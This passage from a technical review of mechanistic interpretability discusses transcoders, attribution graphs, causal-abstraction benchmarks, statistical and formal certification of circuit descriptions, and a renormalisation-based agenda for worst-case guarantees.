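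An SAE defines variables and a map but no equations, so causal abstraction does not apply to it until someone adds a hypothesis about what the features do. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed transcoders as a remedy in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024). A transcoder uses sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it provides a readable substitute for the MLP's computation as well as its state. In models with up to 1.4 billion weights, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and human ratings of interpretability.

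Circuits made of dictionary features can be unfaithful, meaning that their outputs differ greatly from the full model's. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a faithfulness of 0.21 for the sparse-feature circuits that one well-known study actually interpreted. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) found values of 0.07 and 0.23 for two kinds of temporarily ambiguous sentence in a Gemma model. Another circuit scored 3.48 because its logit difference was more than three times the full model's. Including more features brought the scores slowly and unevenly towards 1. Features with clear meanings may therefore be a small and unrepresentative part of what produces the answer.

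### Anthropic's replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced every MLP in a language model at once with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for a smaller, 18-layer model.

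In the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. The sample was demanding because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, but errors in one layer also feed into the next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still reports about 50 percent. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion weights agreed on 98.7 percent of tokens on prompts from that paper's own memory tasks. Agreement depends heavily on how predictable the tokens are, so this does not show that replacement models have become twice as good.

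To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They record what the replacement fails to reproduce at every layer and token and add it back as an error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how strongly each token draws on the others, and the factors that rescale activations between layers. The local model then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly.

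That exact match is no evidence for the features, because it would hold even with an empty dictionary, where the error terms would equal the full MLP outputs. The error terms resemble the fluctuating force in the Mori-Zwanzig equation, since they contain whatever the kept variables leave out and enter the coarse model from outside. The important measure is how much of the influence on the output comes from the error terms rather than the features. In one example, features carried 61 percent of the influence, compared with 37 percent when each layer had its own transcoder.

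With attention and rescaling frozen, the input to each feature is a simple sum over earlier features and error terms:

input to feature *t* = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *a*<sub>*s*</sub> *w*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub>

Here *a*<sub>*s*</sub> is the activation of an earlier feature and *w*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub> is the strength of its connection to *t*. Each term of the sum is an arrow in an attribution graph. Researchers then prune the graph and group similar features by hand. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about a fifth.

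### Changing features in the original model

An attribution graph specifies variables, equations and a map, so one can test it by intervening on the original model. For the prompt 36 + 59, the graph contains separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for "ends in 6", Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as one would expect from the two separate paths, and the new digit matches the last digit of 9 + 9. But reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, when the same reasoning would give 92. The graph was therefore better at predicting which part of the answer would change than what it would change to.

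Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of removing the earlier feature. The researchers then made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 is perfect), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The disagreement grew over further layers, especially in the size of the effects.

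The checks in the case studies are less demanding than the tests behind these figures. They usually change a whole group of features, look at the direction of the effect, and use the range of layers where the effect is largest. They also freeze the attention patterns, so they cannot detect effects that come from changing what the model attends to. The evidence supports the main paths in the published examples more strongly than the individual arrows.

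### A perfect reconstruction that skips a step

A replacement can also match every activation and still misrepresent the mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this with a small network that computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*). Its first layer computes the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to whole input combinations and produced the final answer directly.

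If both XORs are true, setting the first to false in the original network makes the output false. In the transcoder's account, the output should stay true because the final answer does not depend on that intermediate value. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness requires a match only on ordinary data, so it would not exclude this account.

The training penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the length of all of a feature's output vectors joined together. One feature that writes one unit to each of two layers has a joined vector of length √2 (about 1.41), while two features that write one unit each have a combined length of 2. Using an early feature twice therefore incurs a smaller penalty than using a second feature for the later step.

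The evidence from language models is indirect. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the influence in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers. Some of this concentration in early layers may be legitimate, because cross-layer features are meant to merge repeated copies of the same feature. Ameisen and colleagues mention the same risk in a graph about capital cities, where separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer version hid this loop.

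### One prompt or a whole task

The graph for 36 + 59 describes how particular features contributed to one answer, whereas an algorithm for addition predicts the answer to every sum and the effect of changing any intermediate value. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that a local replacement model equals the original only on the given input, because its error terms are specific to that input. Its attention patterns are also specific to that input. A different sum requires a new graph, which may not have the same structure.

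Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which follows a curve near one point. The tangent to *x*² at *x* = 3 is 6*x* − 9. It matches the curve's height and slope there, but at *x* = 5 it gives 21 instead of 25. Similarly, an attribution graph can be accurate for small changes to one run without describing the computation elsewhere.

For addition, the researchers went beyond single prompts. They examined all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found the same kinds of features and connections throughout. Outside such narrow tasks, connections that hold for all prompts are mostly hard to interpret, partly because features that are never active together can still be strongly connected.

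Freezing attention can also remove the part of the computation that needs explaining. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph attributes the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but does not show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model copied the letter B, but not how it identified 1945 as the right answer. Error terms can obscure the computation just as much. When a request for malware used scrambled capitals and spelling, error terms made up almost all of the graph over those words, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

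The verbal labels on features are another source of error. The addition team at first labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Both labels predict activity on 36 + 59, but only the wrong one predicts it on 37 + 58. The team could discover the mistake because they could plot the feature's response to every sum. The same check isn't possible for a refusal feature, because nobody can list every sentence that might activate it. In another case, no single feature was active on all twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", so the label "say 'during'" was too broad for any of them.

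### Which methods find a stated variable?

The other half of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark starts from complete causal models. In the model for multiple-choice questions, for example, one variable is the position of the right answer, and the next step looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the right answer is fourth in the base question and second in the source question. Replacing the base question's position variable with the source question's should make the network give the base question's second letter. If the answer letter is replaced instead, the network should give the source question's answer letter.

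Mueller and colleagues compared distributed alignment search (DAS) with methods that learn which neurons or SAE features to swap, and with swapping the whole vector. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy, in percent, in the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Variable | DAS | Chosen neurons | Chosen SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, simple colour questions | 91 | 73 | 65 | 68 |
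| Answer position, easy science questions | 84 | 82 | 67 | 72 |
| Continent of a city | 83 | 80 | 72 | 62 |
| Language of a city | 70 | 64 | 57 | 57 |
| Carried one in addition | 65 | 58 | 55 | 45 |

DAS has an advantage because it can construct directions to fit the causal model. The comparison between neurons and SAE features is fairer because both methods choose from a fixed list with the same guidance. Neurons did better on every variable in the table. The researchers used publicly available SAEs, so better dictionaries might close the gap, but the result is evidence against the assumption that easily labeled features are also the variables a network computes with.

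An intervention with no effect would score about 50 percent on the questions about cities. On Gemma-2, no method did better than chance at locating the variable for the carried one. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have this variable, or may store it non-linearly.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition, methods with non-linear components improved substantially on the earlier results for locating variables. But a leaderboard that ranks maps only by accuracy cannot distinguish a discovery from a parasite feature. Such a feature is probably what made swaps of the carried one work in Llama.

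### Comparing interpretations without writing them down

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* instead tests whether two networks work in the same way, without requiring a description of how they work. It counts two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Since nobody can list all such networks, the paper samples some by altering parts outside each network's circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged.

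The test then compares the networks' internal states, counting two networks as closer the better a linear map converts one's activations into the other's. If networks A and B share an interpretation, an altered copy of A should be no closer to A than B is. The resulting score, congruity, is near 1 if the networks are about as close to each other as to their own altered copies, and near 0 if each is reliably closer to its own copies.

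The researchers checked this on networks that use known algorithms to decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four algorithms sorted the numbers and two counted them, and each had 100 implementations. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task with two names, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and the paper gives no firm explanation.

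If the method works, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one. But the method compares states on ordinary inputs and does not test what any variable does. The paper's upper bound on the difference between two interpretations also loosens as their implementations become more varied, so it is least informative for vague interpretations. The sampling depends on knowing the circuit. If a supposedly irrelevant part matters, as the completeness test suggests for GPT-2, altering it may produce a network that works differently, and the comparison would then use the wrong set of copies.

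## What guarantee can a passed test carry?

Suppose a description of a network correctly predicts the results of 950 out of 1,000 swaps. Anyone who relies on the description also needs to know how well it predicts the swaps that nobody ran. Statistics can extend the result to the population the swaps came from, and a formal proof can cover every input in a stated set. Physicists can also show that the details a description discards have too little influence to matter, and some of them hope to do the same for networks.

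### From a score to a bound on the average

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats the score of an interpretability test as an estimate of a population average. The researcher declares one probability distribution for inputs and another for interventions. Each trial draws an input and an intervention and produces a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the network and the description disagree and 0 if they agree. The target is θ, the average disagreement over both distributions. For interchange interventions, IIA estimates 1 − θ.

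If the researcher fixes the number of tests *n* in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, gives

|observed average − θ| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*) with probability at least 1 − δ

For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is 3.69, so a margin of ε requires *n* = 3.69/(2ε²) tests. A margin of 0.05 takes about 740 tests, and a margin of 0.01 takes about 18,400. The formula does not depend on the size of the network, so a model with billions of weights needs no more tests than a toy network, although each test takes more compute.

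The formula holds only if the researcher fixes the number of swaps in advance. A researcher who checks after every hundred swaps, and stops when the score looks good, has many chances to be misled instead of one. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each *n*, that all contain θ with probability at least 95 percent, so the researcher can stop at any time. The simplest version gives the *n*th interval an error probability of 0.05 × 6/(π²*n*²), and these probabilities add up to 0.05. After 5,000 swaps its margin is 0.046, compared with 0.019 for a sample size fixed in advance.

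Asiaee also uses a less wasteful version based on betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets against a proposed value *m* of θ. A test with score *B* multiplies the capital by

1 + λ(*B* − *m*)

where the gambler chooses λ before seeing the score. If *m* is the true value, the game is fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The researcher can therefore reject any *m* against which the capital has reached 20. To show that disagreement is below 10 percent, the gambler bets against *m* = 0.1 with λ = −½, the largest bet Asiaee allows. If the network and the description always agree, each test multiplies the capital by 1.05, and it passes 20 after 62 tests. Asiaee's procedure starts with smaller bets and takes 64 tests in this case, while the Hoeffding version takes 889. Across the experiments, betting reduced the number of tests 10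 to 30 times. The saving is this large because the descriptions were nearly always right, so the scores hardly varied.

Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that look likely to fail. This would normally bias the average result, but with the right weights the average is still an unbiased estimate of θ. Suppose a suspicious kind of intervention makes up 1 percent of the declared distribution. The researcher draws 30 percent of the tests from that kind and the rest from the declared distribution, so the suspicious kind makes up 30.7 percent of all tests. Each of its results then gets a weight of 0.01/0.307, or 0.033, and every other result a weight of 1/0.7, or 1.43.

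In Asiaee's experiments, this adaptive sampling did not reduce the number of tests overall. Showing that a poor description scored below 0.70 took a median of 88 tests with random sampling and 118 with the better of two adaptive methods. Certifying a good description at 0.90 took 1,217 tests with random sampling and at least 1,708 with adaptive sampling. But the poor description failed on almost half of the swaps, and adaptive sampling should be more useful when failures are rare and the researcher has a good idea of where they are.

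### One pair of networks, two different claims

Asiaee tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The coarse models were copies of the network with one layer reduced from 512 neurons to 256. Each test made the same interchange intervention on the network and a copy, swapping a random selection of the 256 neurons, and compared their answers. The last column of the table gives the number of tests the betting method needed to certify at least 90 percent agreement when a tenth of the neurons were swapped.

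| How the copy was made | Agreement, half swapped | Agreement, a tenth swapped | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the neurons that vary least | 0.69 | 0.99 | 64 |
| Merge neurons | 0.56 | 0.98 | 93 |
| Drop neurons at random | 0.52 | 0.95 | 249 |

The same copy can therefore be certified at 0.90 under mild swaps and fall far below that under severe ones. Both results are correct, because changing the intervention distribution changes the claim being tested. No reduced copy of any size tested could be certified at 0.90 when half of the neurons were swapped, but even a copy that had lost half of its neurons at random passed when only a tenth were swapped. Such mild swaps presumably leave most answers unchanged, so the certificate may reflect little more than ordinary accuracy.

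The result also depends on the choice of score. For one copy, with half of the neurons swapped, agreement on the answer was 0.67, while a score comparing the full output probabilities was 0.58, and the two intervals did not overlap. Under milder swaps, the difference was too small to detect.

A second experiment used GPT-2 small and the task with two names. Asiaee ran the model on a corrupted prompt, restored the activations of a few attention heads from the clean prompt, and measured how much of the lost logit difference came back. The score counted any overshoot as full recovery. Restoring 13 heads recovered 97 percent on average, and the betting method certified at least 95 percent after 357 tests. Restoring only three name mover heads recovered 96 percent. Those heads copy the answer to the output, so restoring them supplies a result that earlier parts of the model have already computed.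 The certificate is valid for the effect of those heads, but it gives little information about how the model finds the name.

### What a bounded average leaves open

A description can have an average disagreement of at most 1 percent and still fail every swap on 1 percent of inputs. The bound does limit how widespread bad failures can be, since the average would exceed 1 percent if more than 2 percent of inputs failed at least half of their swaps. But it guarantees nothing about any particular input, and it doesn't cover an adversary who searches for inputs that break the description, because those inputs aren't drawn from the declared distribution.

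Ordinary changes in use cause a similar problem. Suppose a certificate correctly bounds disagreement at 1 percent for the original distribution, but 5 percent of the prompts people send are of a kind the tests never included. Disagreement could then be as high as 0.95 × 1 + 5, or about 6 percent.

Choosing the best of many results also weakens a guarantee. If a researcher tries 100 locations in a network and wants 95 percent confidence in all the intervals at once, each interval's error probability can be at most 0.05/100. For a margin of 0.05, that raises the number of tests per location from about 740 to about 1,660. This correction does not work for a trained rotation, because training chooses among infinitely many rotations. Testing the rotation on new data avoids the problem, since training has finished before the tests begin.

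More data doesn't help if the description is wrong in a way the test cannot detect. Asiaee distinguishes estimating a quantity from identifying the causal structure, and claims to solve only the first problem. When Sutter and colleagues used non-linear maps, wrong algorithms got nearly perfect scores on new inputs, so those algorithms would quickly have received a certificate.

### Shortening a proof by understanding the network

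A claim about a network's behavior on a finite set of inputs can be proved by running the network on every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether knowing how a network works makes a shorter proof possible. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks' average accuracy over all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs is 99.92 percent.

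The networks solve the task by attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number increases by one, so the largest number usually dominates the output. Gross and colleagues used this structure to reduce the number of cases to check. For each input, they considered simplified versions that contain only its largest number, its last number and at most one of its other numbers. They proved that if a network of this type is right on all the simplified versions, it is right on the original input. Many inputs share simplified versions, so they don't need to be checked separately.

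Even shorter proofs replace more of the network with the description and assume that the unexplained parts take the values that reduce accuracy the most. Gross and colleagues call this a "pessimal ablation".

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full description | 2 million | 70.2% |

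The guarantee holds even if the description is wrong. A poor description only loosens the bound, because it leaves more unexplained and the proof has to assume the worst about whatever is unexplained. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a general way to grade explanations. The method converts each explanation into a program that computes a lower bound on accuracy, then grades it by how high the bound is and how much computation it takes.

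However, the theorem is about the network's accuracy. Running the network on every input gives the tightest bound without any explanation, so a tight bound alone is no evidence that a description is faithful. A short proof that gives a tight bound is evidence. Gross and colleagues compared proofs that treat the attention scores as depending on a single direction. Bounds were generally tighter for networks in which that approximation was more accurate, but even in the clearest case its accuracy explained only 41 percent of the variation in tightness.

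The main obstacle to longer descriptions is that small errors accumulate. If 100 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, they typically add up to about 0.1. A proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately before multiplying them, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting bound on accuracy was useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

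This would be a serious problem in a deep network. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one could "in principle" build a compact proof from a crosscoder, a dictionary of features shared by several layers. With ε<sub>*l*</sub> for the error bound at layer *l*, the argument has the form

ε<sub>*l*</sub> ≤ *K*<sub>*l*</sub> ε<sub>*l*−1</sub> + new error at layer *l*

where *K*<sub>*l*</sub> is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs. If *K* were 1.1 in each of 32 layers, an error at the start could grow 21-fold. If it were 2, the factor would be about 4 billion. The paper also proposes a measure of the new error that arises when several features act on the same neuron. That measure may be useful for judging dictionaries, but the outline is not a proof about a working language model.

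### Proving that a circuit agrees with the network

One can prove that a circuit gives nearly the same outputs as the network it came from, rather than that the network is accurate. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verification software that calculates limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. They join the network and the circuit into one network with a shared input. The software must then prove that the two outputs for the correct class never differ by more than a set tolerance, for every image close enough to any of a few chosen images. A search removes components one at a time and keeps each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

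They compared these circuits with ones from a search that checks agreement only on the chosen images. The table gives the share of those ordinary circuits that agreed with the network throughout the region. The share is 100 percent by construction for the proved circuits.

| Network's task | Components | Ordinary circuits that held up | Time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
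| Small colour photographs | 72 filters | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Position on a runway | 8 filters | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits were only slightly larger, with about 16 neurons on average for the digits, compared with 13 for the ordinary ones. This is good evidence that agreement at a few points can be fragile, and that a proof can give a stronger guarantee without making the circuit much larger.

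The regions are small, though. Each digit circuit covers three images of the same digit, with changes of at most 0.01 per pixel. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes of 0.05, none of the ordinary circuits remained faithful, and the proved circuits grew to an average of 29 of the 31 neurons, which left almost nothing simplified. The tolerance is also generous for the digits and photographs, where the logit for the correct class could differ by 2. That changes its odds by a factor of about 7 if the other logits stay the same.

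Another version of the proof covers the parts of the network outside the circuit. It requires the circuit's output to stay close to the network's for all values that the network produces in those parts on inputs from a region. This tests unmapped variables more thoroughly than sampling a few replacement values. Only 33 to 63 percent of the circuits found by setting the other parts to zero or to their average passed. Finding each proved circuit took up to 90 minutes.

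Hadad and colleagues also study when a circuit contains no unnecessary components. Suppose a network takes the exclusive or of three components with values *y*, *x* and *x*. The two copies of *x* cancel, so the output is *y*. Removing any one component spoils the result, but removing both copies of *x* does not. Checking components one at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that all three are necessary. They prove that their search avoids this error under two conditions. First, the region of inputs used for the replacement values must include the region where the circuit has to agree with the network. Second, every combination of activations from different inputs in that larger region must also be produced by some single input in it. The second condition is doubtful for trained networks, since swapping activations often creates combinations that no input produces.

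Alpaca is more than 600,000 times larger than the digit network, which has 10,479 weights. Exact verification is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current tools cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) reach larger networks, including GPT-2 small and the image classifier ResNet-101, by guaranteeing instead that the circuit stays the same after a few changes to the set of examples used to find it. They run a circuit-finding method on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keep only the components that it selects consistently. With the default settings for images, the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one example, at 99.9 percent confidence. Other settings cover up to 59 changes. For the task with two names, the certified circuit performed perfectly with 13 percent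 of GPT-2's connections, while the standard method needed 30 percent.

A stable circuit need not be faithful, since a method that returned the same arbitrary circuit every time would be perfectly stable. For example, on one set of difficult photographs, ResNet-101 gets 7 percent right, but the certified circuits get 94 percent right. A circuit that recognises images the network gets wrong does not describe what the network does with them, although Anani and colleagues take the higher accuracy as a sign that the circuits capture the concept better. The test is also lenient. Each circuit is scored only on images of its own class, so one that always output "crocodile" would get a perfect score for crocodiles.

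### Discarding detail one step at a time

Sampling and proof both check a given description. Renormalisation, a set of methods from physics, instead tracks what happens to each part of a description as detail is removed. Each step coarse-grains the system and then rescales it, so that the result has the same form as the original and can be compared with it.

A row of magnetic atoms, each pointing up or down, provides a simple example. Let *K* be the strength of the coupling that makes neighbours point the same way, and *h* the strength of a weak external field, both relative to the thermal energy. We remove every second atom by adding up the probabilities of its two directions, as in the calculation of a potential of mean force. We then treat the wider gap between the remaining atoms as the new unit of distance. The result is another row of the same kind, with new strengths

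tanh *K*′ = (tanh *K*)²

*h*′ ≈ *h*(1 + tanh 2*K*)

| Atoms kept | Coupling *K* | Field *h* |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| Every second | 0.66 | 0.020 |
| Every fourth | 0.35 | 0.037 |
| Every eighth | 0.11 | 0.059 |

Physicists call the field relevant because it grows at each step, and the coupling irrelevant because it shrinks. At large enough scales, every such row looks like nearly independent atoms in a field. The original coupling still matters, but only through its effect on the strength of that field. "Irrelevant" has a precise meaning here because physicists can calculate how quickly a term's influence fades.

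In a two-dimensional grid of magnetic atoms, removing atoms in this way gives an exact description, but one in which distant atoms interact directly. Dropping those long-range interactions restores the simple form but makes the description approximate.

### A research agenda for networks

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose to develop similar methods for neural networks. They want to prove that, given a coarse description, no disturbance confined to the discarded directions can change a chosen output by more than ε. Such a theorem would cover rare and deliberately chosen disturbances as well as typical ones. It would be the neural-network counterpart of the error bounds in molecular dynamics.

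So far this is a proposal. Greenspan and colleagues sketch the agenda's two planned products, a toy model of how networks organise features at different scales and a general tool that extracts descriptions at a chosen scale, and leave their development to future work. They don't claim that networks can be renormalised in the strict sense used in physics, and they think a probabilistic bound is a more realistic first goal than a strict one. Despite the title, the first guarantees might therefore allow exceptions, and their value would depend on how rare the exceptions were and whether an adversary could find them.

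Causal abstraction specifies when a coarse description is right but gives no rule for choosing how coarse it should be. The agenda adds a proposed theory of scales, which would rank features by their influence on a chosen output and predict which ones are safe to drop.

### Do networks have usable scales?

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, are the clearest candidate. They settle the overall composition at high noise levels and fill in textures and edges at lower ones, so the noise level orders features from coarse to fine. In language models, the topic and speaker usually change slowly over a text, while the grammar changes from word to word. Similarly, when researchers enlarge a feature dictionary, a feature for scientists may split into separate features for Einstein and Turing. But researchers choose the dictionary's size, so the split does not prove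 that the network itself has two levels.

Greenspan and colleagues also note that activations in trained networks vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, and that the spectra of matrices describing a network's behaviour can have wide gaps between large and small values. They conjecture that these patterns reflect a hierarchy of features.

In the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, one matrix determines how strongly each number attracts attention, and its largest component is about 620 times as strong as the next. Discarding the finer detail in the other components lowered the guaranteed accuracy only from 70.2 to 67.5 percent when the proof bounded their effect carefully. With a cruder bound on the same components, the guarantee dropped to 28.4 percent. Another part of these networks, the direct path from input to output, contributes almost nothing in practice,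 yet with the crude bound on its smaller components, the guaranteed accuracy was only 0.0003 percent. A wide gap between components therefore helps only if one can also prove that the smaller ones contribute little. These results come from networks with a single layer.

In larger networks, it is unclear what "nearby" means. Renormalisation works well in physics largely because most interactions are between close neighbours, so distant details can affect a region only through what lies between. In a transformer, the first token can directly affect the last, and a neuron can receive input from every activation in the previous layer. Distance could be defined by position in the text or by how similarly the network processes two inputs, but these definitions may conflict. Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that a poor choice of definition could produce coarse descriptions that are cryptic and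 full of long-range connections.

Low variance also does not guarantee low influence. In the subspace illusion, the dormant direction does not vary at all on ordinary inputs, but activating it changes the output. The agenda's term for this danger, taken from physics, is "dangerously irrelevant", which describes something that shrinks under coarse-graining but still affects large-scale behaviour. Fine detail in the input did not average out before reaching the output in the digit network of Hadad and colleagues, where pixel changes of at most 0.005 made more than half of the ordinary circuits disagree with the network.

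Greenspan and colleagues suggest checks that researchers could already run, such as disturbing a language model's low-variance directions and measuring how much its outputs change. A large effect would show that a proposed scale is wrong, but a small one would be less conclusive because, without a theorem, it again bounds only the average effect of the disturbances sampled. Greenspan and colleagues expect rigorous separation of scales to appear first in toy models, particularly networks trained on artificial data whose hierarchy the researchers built.
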